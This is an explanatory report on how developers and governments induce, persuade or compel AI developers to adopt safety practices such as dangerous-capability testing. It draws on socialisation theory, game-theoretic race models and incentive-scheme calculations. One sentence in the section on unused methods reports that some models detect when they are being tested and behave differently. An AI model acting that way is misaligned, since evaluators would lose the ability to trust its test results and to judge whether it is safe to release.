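# How AI Developers and Governments Get Others to Adopt Safety Practices

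## Three ways to get others to adopt a safety practice

An AI safety practice is a specific thing that an AI developer does to reduce the risk of serious harm. For example, a developer may test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. Such a practice does not spread by itself. Testing takes money and staff time, it can delay a launch, and a bad result may oblige the developer to withhold something that a competitor is willing to sell. These losses in money, time, capability and competitive position make up the *safety cost* of the practice. A developer may fall behind if it accepts these losses and its rivals do not, so it has a reason to wait even if it thinks testing is worthwhile.

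Another developer or a government may still want it to test. In this report, the *leader* is the developer or government that tries to get other developers to test, and a *follower* is one of those developers. The leader does not need to have the most capable model, and a government may have no model at all.

Suppose the leader wants a follower to test every model before release. One way is *inducement*, which means changing the follower's incentives so that adopting the practice is in its interest. A government could refuse to buy models from developers that skip the tests. A leading developer could give away its testing tools, or share intelligence about attacks only with companies that test. The follower's managers may then run the tests even if they still think them a waste of time.

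*Reconstruction* changes the follower's governance or organisation from outside, and requires the authority to impose the change. An actor with that authority could force the follower to set up a safety committee that can stop a release. The committee would then insist on tests, and management would not have to agree because it would no longer decide alone.

The leader could also try *persuasion*, which means changing what the follower's decision-makers believe or value without rewarding or penalizing their choice. For example, the leader might show the follower's executives and senior scientists the results of tests in which an apparently harmless model gave real help to an attacker, explain how the tests work, and let them draw their own conclusions.

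Real cases mix these mechanisms. A published test result may convince a follower's scientists that a danger is real, and it may also penalize the follower by frightening its customers. The mechanisms differ in why the follower adopts the practice, which is often hard for an outsider to find out.

Success also comes in degrees. *Formal adoption* means that a follower has announced or published the practice, perhaps in a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it will apply. *Working adoption* means that the follower carries out the practice in its actual decisions. If the practice is testing, for example, the follower tests the models that matter early enough to affect the launch, and acts on the results. *Internalisation* means that the follower would keep the practice if the reward, penalty or outside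 control went away. A developer can reach working adoption without formal adoption, by testing diligently and publishing nothing. If a developer tests every model to keep a government contract, its testing will not show whether it has internalised the practice until the contract ends.

### How pressure can turn into belief

The division into three mechanisms comes from the study of states. In *Socialization and hegemonic power*, the political scientists Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990) asked how a hegemon, a state strong enough to dominate international politics, gets weaker states to go along with the order it wants. They accepted the common answer, threats and promises, and added a second source of power, socialisation, in which the leaders of the weaker state come to hold the hegemon's norms as their own and act on them. A hegemon that achieves this spends less on soldiers and subsidies, and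 its order may last after its power declines.

They use "norms" to mean the general principles behind a vision of international order. Norms lie between deep philosophical beliefs and narrow judgements about which policy best serves short-term interests, and attitudes to particular issues follow from them. In AI, a comparable norm might be that a developer should know what a model can do before releasing it to the public. Support for testing before release would follow from this norm, but a manager could hold the norm and still think a given test is badly designed.

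Ikenberry and Kupchan describe three routes to socialisation, which differ in the order in which beliefs and policies change:

- **Persuasion:** the hegemon works on foreign leaders through diplomacy, cultural exchange and study abroad; their norms change, and policy change follows.
- **Inducement:** the hegemon uses economic and military incentives to change the weaker state's policy; its leaders come to accept the principles behind the policy later, if at all.
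- **Reconstruction:** the hegemon intervenes directly, remakes the weaker state's political institutions and so imposes the policy; the leaders grow used to the institutions and gradually accept them as their own.

In their account, each chain ends in internalisation. A leader in AI may settle for less. If it expects to keep its reward or penalty in place for as long as the practice matters, working adoption is enough, whether or not the follower believes in the practice. If it expects to lose its leverage sooner, success depends on whether the follower comes to believe in the practice before then.

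Ikenberry and Kupchan give three reasons why people who comply under pressure might come to believe in what they are doing, even though people often resent being pressured. One is domestic politics. A government that complies with a foreign power looks weak at home, and it can protect itself by claiming that the policy is right in principle. Its opponents may also adopt the new norms so they can attack incumbents who follow the new policy but still preach the old norms. In both cases politicians adopt the norms because doing so helps them politically. Similarly, a chief executive who accepted testing under pressure from a large customer might rather tell the staff that testing is the responsible thing to do than admit that the customer insisted.

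Another reason is psychological. People who act against their beliefs feel some discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance, and can relieve it by changing their beliefs. In the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, beliefs also change to fit behavior, because people need beliefs that explain and justify what they do. The last reason is learning. Officials from weaker states take part in a hegemon's institutions year after year, and through this contact they may come to share the assumptions behind them.

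Ikenberry and Kupchan offer three hypotheses about the conditions under which socialisation happens. First, it happens mainly after wars and political crises, when the hegemon is trying to recast the international order and says clearly what norms it wants, while leaders elsewhere have lost credibility and are looking for new ideas and allies. They consider both the hegemon's effort and the other leaders' search necessary. Second, a norm may take root among the public first, but it changes what a state does only when the people who govern accept it, or when people who already accept it come to govern. Third, persuasion alone is insufficient. Leaders adopt the hegemon's norms after coercion or material incentives, although they can come to believe in those norms in a way that the incentives no longer explain.

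They add some qualifications that they do not test but that matter in practice. Some ideas are more appealing than others, and elites find a norm harder to adopt the further it is from what they already believe. A hegemon that meets resistance may also revise its own principles. Once others have adopted a norm, they can use it against the hegemon, particularly when the hegemon stops living up to it. The United States spent decades urging Europeans to give up their empires, then faced doubts about its sincerity when its own policy in the Third World became more interventionist in the 1960s and 1970s.

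### The cases behind the theory

President Woodrow Wilson's diplomacy at the end of the First World War is the closest thing to a test of persuasion alone. Wilson wanted to replace secret treaties and balances of power with disarmament, free trade and a league of nations. He appealed directly to the European public, and in December 1918 crowds in France and Britain welcomed him as a hero. Their governments were much less enthusiastic. The British prime minister, Lloyd George, had moved towards liberal war aims during 1918, when the left was gaining ground and he needed its support. He moved back after victory strengthened the Conservatives. In France, Clemenceau opposed Wilson throughout. The peace treaty included the League of Nations and provisions on open diplomacy, trade barriers and armaments, but also the heavy reparations and the occupation of the Rhineland that Wilson had hoped to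 avoid.

Ikenberry and Kupchan attribute this partial failure to the security of the governing coalitions and the lack of American economic or military help to back the programme. Both explanations are plausible, which is a problem for their third hypothesis. Wilson had neither a receptive elite nor anything to offer it, so we cannot tell from this case which he needed more. Persuasion did have some effect later, though it was a doubtful success. They credit Wilson's ideas with markedly affecting the pace of British rearmament in the 1930s.

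After 1945 the United States had a great deal to offer other countries. It first set strict conditions, making Britain promise, in return for a loan in 1945–46, to end discriminatory trade controls and the preferences it gave its empire. Within weeks the terms led to a massive drain on British reserves, and Britain had to suspend the convertibility of its currency. From 1947 the Marshall Plan offered Western Europe far more aid with less pressure. European economies grew, governments associated the growth with American principles, and the aid helped centrist coalitions against opponents on the left and right. The Americans also came to accept exemptions that left European states free to pursue full employment and social welfare, and this compromise took hold in Europe. The loan and the Marshall Plan both offered money for much the same end, but the Marshall Plan, whose terms the recipients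 could meet, worked better.

The Allies had the authority of occupying powers in Germany and Japan. The occupation of Germany produced a federal system, along with trade liberalisation and a currency reform that German officials also championed. In Japan, the occupation authorities drafted a constitution, which took effect on 3 May 1947, and cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from close to half to a tenth. They had less success in breaking up the industrial conglomerates, and gave up part of the attempt for the sake of economic recovery. Ikenberry and Kupchan think the United States attempted more in these two countries than in Britain and France at least partly because German and Japanese norms were so far from the ones it was promoting.

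Japan came to embrace the constitution even though many of its officials and industrialists kept their positions. Ikenberry and Kupchan read this as confirmation that beliefs had changed, since many of the same people were still in place. This is reasonable evidence, but defeat had discredited the old order before anyone rewrote a constitution, and they concede that both countries might have moved towards democracy without the occupation.

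Britain ruled India and Egypt in different ways. In India the British brought in their language, law and schools, and a new class of lawyers, officials and teachers owed its position to them. Ikenberry and Kupchan argue that this class came to believe in British liberal principles, and that British rule lasted longer and cost less as a result. The Indian elite later used the same principles against the empire. In Egypt, which Britain occupied in 1882, the British governed through the established landlords and merchants, who cooperated for the benefits. When cooperation broke down, there were no shared beliefs to sustain British rule. The number of British officials rose from 286 to 662 between 1896 and 1906, the authorities hired some fifty thousand informants, and Egypt gained formal independence in 1922.

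These were systems of domination, a word Ikenberry and Kupchan use themselves. Their theory is about how a norm takes hold and doesn't address whether anyone ought to hold it. A leader could spread a useless safety practice by the same means as a good one.

Ikenberry and Kupchan call their cases "plausibility probes", meant to formulate and try out first hypotheses in a field with little earlier work. Including both successes and failures strengthens their evidence, but they looked at the early years of each relationship and asked how and when socialisation occurs, not how much it affects outcomes. They also acknowledge that socialisation is hard to measure, because states may adopt the same policy out of fear or conviction, and historians have to infer beliefs from speeches and conduct. The difference is clearest when the hegemon loses its power to coerce and other states either keep the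 policy or drop it. A handful of such cases can make a mechanism credible, but is too few to estimate how often it works.

### From states to AI developers

No published work appears to apply this theory to AI developers, so the case for using it has to rest on argument. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) draws on international political economy, a field in which scholars treat transnational corporations as wielding power and defending their interests much as states do. That makes it less odd to describe companies in terms devised for states, but it does not establish that one company has the kind of power over another that the United States had over Britain in 1946.

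The parts of the theory about individuals carry over best, because executives are as prone as ministers to dissonance, self-justification and the habits formed by years on the same committee. The point about elites also applies to developers. A developer's researchers and the public may both favour a practice, but it reaches working adoption only when those who control budgets and release dates accept it or lose the power to refuse. A leader should therefore know who these people are, and whether any of them would gain within the company by adopting the practice. The bargaining after 1945 suggests that followers will adopt a practice in modified form, with exceptions where it is burdensome.

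This theory's idea of dominance applies poorly to AI because power over AI is more scattered. A hegemon in the theory combines military strength with control over raw materials, markets and capital, and it can carry out a threat with little harm to itself. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) builds on the political economist Susan Strange's work on the power to shape the frameworks within which others act. It finds such power in finance, infrastructure, supply chains, standards, cloud platforms and regulation, as well as in the ownership of models and data. A developer with the best model may depend on other companies for several of these, and its rivals may not depend on it for any.

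It also does not have the best model for long. The research organisation Epoch AI measured how long each successive model stayed at the top of its capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks (*GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The next longest lead was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The median lead among the 17 models that took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026 was about seven weeks.

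The figures exaggerate the turnover somewhat. They count any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. They also count models rather than developers. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days immediately before o1 did, so OpenAI led for more than six months. Even so, in a separate Epoch AI comparison, the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

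By late 2026, which developer led depended on the measure. In the week of 16–22 November, Google was first on the general ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, and Anthropic was first on its ranking for web interface work, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up on a Chinese technology site. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

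Ikenberry and Kupchan judge that American efforts in Western Europe and Japan had succeeded by the middle to late 1950s, about ten years after they began. A technical lead of a few weeks or months is too short to sustain the material pressure that such a slow process needs. If a developer wants to use inducement to get others to internalise a practice, what it offers or withholds must still matter to them after the developer falls in the rankings.

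American officials wanted Europe to recover because they thought a prosperous and united Europe would fit better into the order they were building. A leading AI developer, by contrast, competes with its followers for customers, and a practice it urges on them may raise their costs more than its own. So the followers have reason to suspect its advice even when the advice is good.

Of all the cases, then, Wilson's is the closest to an AI developer's. He was promoting norms in a community where, as Ikenberry and Kupchan observe, no single nation claimed clear economic, military or ideological dominance. If the parallel holds, a developer that relies on argument should expect warm support from outsiders and some of its rivals' staff. It should also expect rivals to adopt the parts of a practice that require little sacrifice, and their managers to resist wherever the practice touches something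 they consider vital. This prediction rests on one case, but the events of 2026 offer some chance to test it. The crisis hypothesis can also be applied to AI, with a serious accident or public scandal in place of war, though an accident at one developer might not discredit the managers of another.

Reconstruction has no real equivalent between independent companies. Ikenberry and Kupchan argue that it can occur only after a war or under formal empire, when the hegemon has taken responsibility for governing the other state, and no developer governs a competitor. Governments differ because they have legal authority over the companies in their territory. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats even full state control as a real possibility in both countries. It notes that the US Department of War's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026, over military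 uses of AI, prompted public debate about when a government would decide that a laboratory is too important to leave in private hands.

A government can also require a practice without changing who manages the company. According to War on the Rocks, the Chinese standard TC260-003 requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the source if more than five per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, which includes material the Communist Party finds politically inconvenient. The standard also directs developers to suspend service to users who repeatedly try to make a model produce forbidden output. To the extent that developers comply to avoid penalties, this is inducement, though of a kind that no company could apply to another.

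The comparison with an occupying power holds only inside a government's own jurisdiction. The US government has legal authority over American developers and can use it to change how they are run. With a developer in China, it can only offer or withhold benefits, or try to persuade. The Chinese government is in the same position with a developer in California.

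## Finding out why a developer has not adopted a practice

Suppose a follower releases its models without testing them for dangerous capabilities. A leader who wants to change this should first find out which of at least five possible reasons applies. Testing may cost too much. The follower may expect its rivals not to test and be unwilling to do it alone. Its managers may not believe in the danger, or may doubt that these tests would detect it. It may lack the people or software to test properly. Or the people who favour testing may have no say in the decision because of how the follower is governed.

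Asking a developer why it has not adopted a practice helps only a little. A company that wants to save money can say that the science is immature, which sounds better, and few companies will admit that management overruled the safety staff. An outsider can learn more from what the company does, though every sign in this table has other possible explanations.

| Reason | What an outsider may see |
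|---|---|
| Cost | The follower runs the quick tests and skips the slow ones, or drops tests when a launch is close |
| Rivals | It calls for a rule that binds everyone, and starts testing soon after a close rival does |
| Disbelief | It turns down free tools and funding, and its scientists criticise the tests in detail |
| Lack of skill or tools | It runs tests badly or late, and improves quickly with outside help |
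| Governance | Its safety staff recommend tests that never happen, or resign and complain in public |

Cost and fear of rivals are the hardest reasons to tell apart, because part of the cost of a safety practice depends on what rivals do. A developer pays for staff time whatever its rivals do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It risks losing less if those competitors accept the same delay.

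### A game with two developers

A simple game separates the two reasons. Two developers decide independently whether to test. Each number is one developer's payoff, which accounts for revenue, reputation and the risk of an accident.

| | The other tests | The other does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 3 | 0 |
| **Do not test** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

The two developers each do better if both test (3) than if neither does (1). Whether they test depends on how much a developer gets for being the only one that doesn't.

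Suppose a developer gets 4 if it refuses to test while its rival tests, and 3 if both test. If the rival doesn't test, the developer gets 1 by refusing and 0 by testing. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Testing leaves the developer 1 worse off whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to test even if it is certain that the rival will. Someone would have to add a reward of more than 1 to make testing the better choice, since at exactly 1 the developer is indifferent.

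If the lone refuser instead gets only 2, perhaps because customers prefer the tested product, the best choice depends on what the rival does. If a developer thinks its rival will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 3*p* on average, and refusing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Testing is at least as good as refusing when *p* is at least one half. In this version, called a Stag Hunt, assurance can be enough, because a developer that becomes confident that its rival will test has reason to test too, without any payment.

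A payment still helps in the Stag Hunt, and it can be small and temporary. With a reward of 0.5 for testing, a developer gains by testing if the probability that the other will test is above one quarter, instead of one half. Once both are testing, neither gains by stopping when the reward ends, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma both would stop.

Public statements rarely show which game a developer is in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. An executive could truthfully give these answers in either game, because in both a developer does better when everyone adopts the practice (3) than when no one does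 (1). A developer's behavior after a rival has adopted the practice is better evidence.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the exchange to introduce a model of two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profits from going further, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. When the risk is relatively high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. So the same two developers could be in a Prisoner's Dilemma when the risk is low and something like a Stag Hunt when it is high.

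Managers act on the risk they perceive, so disbelief is connected to the other reasons. If new evidence convinces them that an accident is more likely than they thought, and that refusing alone is therefore worth less than 3, assurance about rivals starts to matter. The evidence may be necessary even if it doesn't get them to test by itself.

Developers in a Prisoner's Dilemma can also have reason to cooperate if the game is repeated. Suppose each developer tests until the other refuses, and then never tests again. A developer that refuses gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If the chance of another round is always at least one in three, a developer gains nothing by refusing. The threat works only if each developer can see whether the other has tested.

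### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, generalise this game. All three were then at OpenAI. By cooperation they mean that companies keep up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development while still competing on everything else. A company cooperates when the average payoff from doing so, given its estimate of what the other will do, exceeds the average payoff from refusing. Five factors make this likelier, and each corresponds to a number in the game:

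- **High trust:** the company is more confident that the other will cooperate (a higher *p*).
- **Shared upside:** it expects more from mutual cooperation (the 3).
- **Low exposure:** it expects to lose less if it cooperates alone (the 0).
- **Low advantage:** it expects to gain less by refusing while the other cooperates (the 4 or 2).
- **Shared downside:** it expects a worse result if nobody cooperates (the 1).

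OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives examples from other industries. An EU directive required electronics manufacturers to use lead-free solder. A manufacturer that kept using lead could not sell in the EU, so those that complied risked losing little to it. A maker of USB connectors gains little by departing from the standard, because its connectors would not fit most devices. After the Three Mile Island accident showed American nuclear operators how much they all stood to lose, they created and funded a private body to inspect their plants.

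These examples illustrate the factors but don't test them. Regulators enforced the solder rule, for instance, so it provides little evidence about whether companies would cooperate without enforcement. The framework also assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, since they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. When that is true, a developer loses less by testing.

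They admit that real companies can cooperate to different degrees, misread one another and underinvest in safety without meaning to. The model also treats each company as a single decision-maker, so it cannot represent a company whose scientists want to test and whose managers do not. The five factors therefore help identify problems of cost, fear of rivals and some mistaken beliefs about risk, but not a governance problem.

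### How many rivals there are and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would sacrifice in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that it avoids a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

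They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. With a maximum skill of 2, an enmity of 1 and two teams, their formulas give no risk of disaster if no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own skill and 42 per cent if each also knows the others' skills. With five teams, the corresponding risks are 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

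More teams generally mean more risk because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. Risk also rises when teams know their own strength or their rivals', because they can then tell when cutting safety is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a front-runner that knows a rival is close does so to stay ahead.

Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters enough, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than to know only their own.

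Later models support, with qualifications, the result on the number of laboratories. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that can put computing power into research that makes their AI more capable, at the risk of a catastrophe that would hit them all. With two laboratories, each puts 11 per cent of its computing into this research. With three, each puts in 50 per cent, and with four, 95 per cent, the most the model allows. The figure rises because each extra laboratory is another rival to take customers from and reduces the share of the total danger that each laboratory counts as its own.

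That calculation assumes that the number of laboratories doesn't change the total danger at any given research effort. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, the laboratories may respond by slowing down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. The percentages are only illustrative, because Gan assumes the figure of 50 per cent for three laboratories and fits the strength of competition to it.

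In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that disclosure has two opposing effects on states racing to build a dangerous military technology. States compete less if they discover that they are far apart, and more if they discover that they are close. Disclosure can also prevent dangerous races that start because a state wrongly believes it is behind. Because leads in AI are short, disclosure would more often reveal that developers are close.

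In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Openness has mixed effects in their earlier model. When firms trust each other moderately, quicker detection can at first make matters worse, because each would rather wait to see the other stop.

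A leader who wants to reassure followers should therefore distinguish between publishing how capable its models are and letting others check how it behaves. The case for allowing checks is stronger, although it rests on theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence that competitive position matters. Players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. A company with lawyers, investors and a reputation may behave differently from a person playing a short game.

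### When the methods exist but developers don't use them

In May 2026 scientists, officials and staff of leading AI developers met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Their conclusion was an expert judgement, not a count of incidents, but it suggests that a lack of methods is often not the main obstacle.

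They are a bigger obstacle for some practices than for others. For AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, the participants considered the science comparatively mature. Developers can filter such material out of training data and use software to detect it in a model's output. But the field lacked common standards, wider adoption, and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Testing for dangerous capabilities is less mature, partly because some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A developer that doubts the tests may be right about some of them, so the leader should check before treating the doubt as an excuse.

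Governance can block a practice that nobody in the company openly opposes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In her account, an organisation departs from its own safety norms, nothing bad happens, and it gradually comes to see the departure as normal. NASA's engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's rubber seals for years, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in the cold. By then, anyone who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and managers overruled the engineers.

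Barkett and colleagues argue that commercial pressure makes AI developers see safety work as an obstacle, and that every uneventful release makes the next one easier to approve. Problems that safety researchers report may never reach the people who set release dates, and even when they do, the researchers may have no power to change the decision. Barkett and colleagues also argue that outside oversight is weak, since developers largely write the policies meant to restrain them and judge their own compliance. A developer can complete every test in its policy and still release a dangerous model.

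Their evidence does not establish that this is happening. They cite revisions to developers' safety policies and safety researchers who left and publicly criticised their employers, but concede that both are also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They chose the three disasters they study because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how an organisation drifts but not how often drift ends in disaster. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA did.

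They do propose a way to distinguish drift from learning. A developer that is learning would revise its policies after new information about safety emerges, while one that is drifting would revise them after competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and make them more permissive over time. An outsider could try this with published policies, but would need many revisions to see a pattern, and rivals now launch so often that almost any revision will come soon after a launch.

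### What happens when the diagnosis is wrong

A leader that mistakes a Prisoner's Dilemma for a Stag Hunt may start testing and publish proof to reassure its rival. The rival still doesn't test, and its payoff rises from 1 to 4 while the leader's falls from 1 to 0. The result in Gan's model is less extreme. If one laboratory slows down slightly, the others do not respond, and if it slows down a lot, they slow only part of the way. The opposite mistake is less harmful, because a leader that pays a follower who only needed assurance still gets the testing but spends more than it had to.

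A subsidy can also hide a follower's doubts about a practice. If the follower's managers think the tests are meaningless, the subsidy may get them to run the tests but not act on the results. The leader then sees formal adoption, and perhaps a published report, but the follower's release decisions stay the same.

If the obstacle is instead governance, but the leader treats it as disbelief, the leader sends evidence to the follower's scientists. They already agree and do not control the release date, so nothing changes. If the follower only lacks skill, but the leader mistakes its poor tests for bad faith and penalises it, the follower may publish whatever tests it can manage, and customers may trust a model that nobody has tested properly.

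A leader can avoid some of these mistakes by starting with a small offer, such as lending the follower tools and engineers for one release. If the follower starts testing, money or skill was probably the obstacle. If not, the leader could address the fear of testing alone by proposing that both companies test their next models and have an outsider confirm that they did. A refusal is harder to interpret than an acceptance, because the follower may have more than one reason. A follower that lacks tools and also fears testing alone might refuse each offer when made separately but accept both together.

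## Working out how large and how credible an inducement must be

A leader who concludes that cost or fear of rivals is holding a follower back still has to decide how much to offer or threaten. An inducement that is too small may achieve nothing, so a leader with half the necessary budget may get no adoption rather than half. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulates AI companies, users and regulators, starting from 64 mixtures of cooperative and uncooperative behavior. When rewards and penalties were both small, every simulation ended without cooperation.

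### Getting developers to join, and to comply once they have

Consider a voluntary scheme whose members promise to test every model before release. Members get some benefit, such as shared tools or access to contracts, and pay a penalty if the scheme concludes that they broke the promise. Five quantities decide whether it works:

- *C* is the safety cost of testing.
- *V* is the value of membership.
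- *F* is the penalty.
- *p* is the chance that the scheme penalises a member that cheats.
- *q* is the chance that it wrongly penalises an honest member.

A developer that stays out gets 0. An honest member gets *V* − *C* − *qF* on average, and a cheating member gets *V* − *pF*. Members therefore comply if

(*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *C*

and an honest developer joins if

*V* ≥ *C* + *qF*.

Honest and cheating members both receive the benefit *V*, so it does not appear in the compliance condition. Increasing *V* attracts members but gives them no additional reason to be honest.

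Suppose testing costs $60 million, the penalty for skipping it is $200 million, and the scheme penalises 40 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest members. Cheating saves a member $60 million but raises its expected penalty by $70 million (0.35 × $200 million), so members comply. An honest member pays $60 million for testing and expects to lose another $10 million to mistaken penalties, so membership must be worth at least $70 million to it.

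If the scheme catches only 20 per cent of cheats, the penalty must rise to $400 million to keep members honest. That doubles honest members' expected loss from mistaken penalties to $20 million, so membership must now be worth $80 million.

More generally, the smallest penalty that works is *C*/(*p* − *q*). With that penalty, membership must be worth at least *Cp*/(*p* − *q*). The table applies these formulas to a safety cost of $60 million.

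| Cheats penalised | Honest members penalised | Smallest penalty | Membership must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | $171M | $69M |
| 20% | 5% | $400M | $80M |
| 50% | 20% | $200M | $100M |
| 40% | 0% | $150M | $60M |

An inspector who acts on weaker evidence penalises more of the cheats but also more of the honest members. In the third row the scheme catches half of all cheats, more than in any other row, but it has to offer the most to attract members. Better detection means telling cheats and honest members apart more reliably. If the scheme cannot tell them apart at all, so that *p* equals *q*, no penalty will produce compliance.

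Better detection also raises *C* if inspectors need staff time and access to unreleased models. In the example, raising the detection rate from 20 to 40 per cent stops being worthwhile for members once it adds $10 million to the safety cost, because membership would then have to be worth $80 million again.

The conditions so far assume that cheating only saves a developer the cost of testing. The developer may also gain by launching earlier than its honest rivals, though it will have to spend something to hide the cheating. If the early launch brings in $30 million and concealment costs $10 million, the expected difference in penalties has to cover $80 million instead of $60 million, and the smallest penalty rises from $171 million to $229 million.

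Membership may also be worth more when more rivals belong, since each member then has less to fear from competitors that skip the tests. Suppose it is worth $20 million by itself, plus up to $100 million more in proportion to the share of competitors that have joined. With the original penalty of $200 million, developers will want to join only once half of their competitors have. The scheme could therefore fail even though every developer would stay if all had joined. A leader can solve this problem by paying the first members extra until enough others have joined, as in the Stag Hunt version of the two-developer game.

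A leading developer usually can't fine anyone, so the most it can do is withdraw the benefit. The penalty is then also *V*, and members comply only if (*p* − *q*)*V* is at least *C*. With the original detection rates, the benefit must be worth $171 million, whereas about $70 million could be enough in a scheme that can impose fines. Having to offer a larger benefit is a serious disadvantage for a company that wants to act alone.

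All these figures assume that managers know the probabilities and respond to average gains and losses, which real people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who chose unsafe development risked a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often they chose it. In an analysis the experimenters had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. Although the setback was a hazard of the race rather than a punishment, a leader should still leave a margin above the calculated minimum and tell followers what their rivals are doing.

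### Rewards and penalties during a race

The value of cheating also depends on how close a developer is to winning something large. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers racing over many rounds. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions and advances at speed 1, or ignores them and advances at a higher speed *s*. Each round brings in a little revenue. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, which the two split equally if they tie. A winner that ignored the precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

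In this evolutionary model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than work out their best move. Let *d* be the probability of disaster for a winner that never took precautions. If both developers ignore the precautions, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *d*. Both would do better if they both took precautions when *d* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But if only one developer ignores them, it takes the whole prize. Because of this temptation, precautions spread by themselves only if *d* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

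If ignoring precautions makes a developer 50 per cent faster, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers take precautions without any inducement. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all be better off taking precautions, but copying the winners leads most of them to stop, so an inducement could help in this range. Starting safely and then copying a rival's last move doesn't help in this model, although this kind of reciprocity often works in repeated games.

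In Han and colleagues' model, developers can induce each other to act safely. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it. It can also speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows down the developer that takes it.

In the range where inducements are needed, penalties usually reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do. Penalties can help even if they slow the punisher as much as the rival. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow the giver, and they work better than penalties only when both effects are large. For example, when *s* is 1.5 and developers give up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a rival's, those that reward each other have the advantage over unsafe developers when the risk is above 44 per cent, instead of 78 per cent. But a safe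 developer that accepts such help and gives none does better still, so rewarders remain rare in the model, although they help other safe developers to spread.

The results still hold when Han and colleagues add a chance that an unsafe developer is caught and loses its earnings for that round, because the prize is so large that little besides speed matters. A leader should therefore compare a penalty with what the follower expects from winning, which may be far more than a year's revenue. A penalty that delays the launch may work better than a fine that the follower can pay out of its winnings.

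When the risk is below the lower threshold, the developers themselves are better off going fast. Penalties that are easy to impose and have a large effect can stop them from doing so, which Han and colleagues count as a loss of useful innovation. Rewards do not have this effect in their model. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that penalties may be more effective once the risk is clearly high.

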